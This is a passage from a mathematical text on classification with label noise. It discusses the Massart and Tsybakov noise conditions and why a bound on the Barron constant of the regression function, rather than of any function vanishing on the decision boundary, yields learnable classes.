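| The same line, 10% of labels flipped | 0.1 | infinite | 1 | Barron-type boundary with a noise condition |

Flipping 10% of the labels does not move the boundary, but the theorems of Caragea and colleagues and of García and Petersen no longer apply. The noise is mild, since $\eta$ stays 0.4 away from $1/2$ everywhere. This is the Massart noise condition. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) explains that the weaker Tsybakov condition, with exponent $\alpha$, also allows a small fraction of inputs with arbitrarily heavy noise.

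In all these cases the boundary is the set where some Barron function is zero. Petersen and Voigtlaender point out that this condition alone is no real restriction. Some smooth function takes any desired signs at any finite set of points, and dividing it by a large enough number makes its Barron constant arbitrarily small without changing the signs. The resulting class has infinite VC dimension, so no rule can learn it with a guarantee that holds for all distributions. A bound on the constant of $\eta$ avoids this problem because $\eta$ also determines the excess risk of a wrong label. Scaling $\eta - \frac12$ towards zero lowers the constant and leaves the boundary in place, but it reduces that excess risk in the same proportion.
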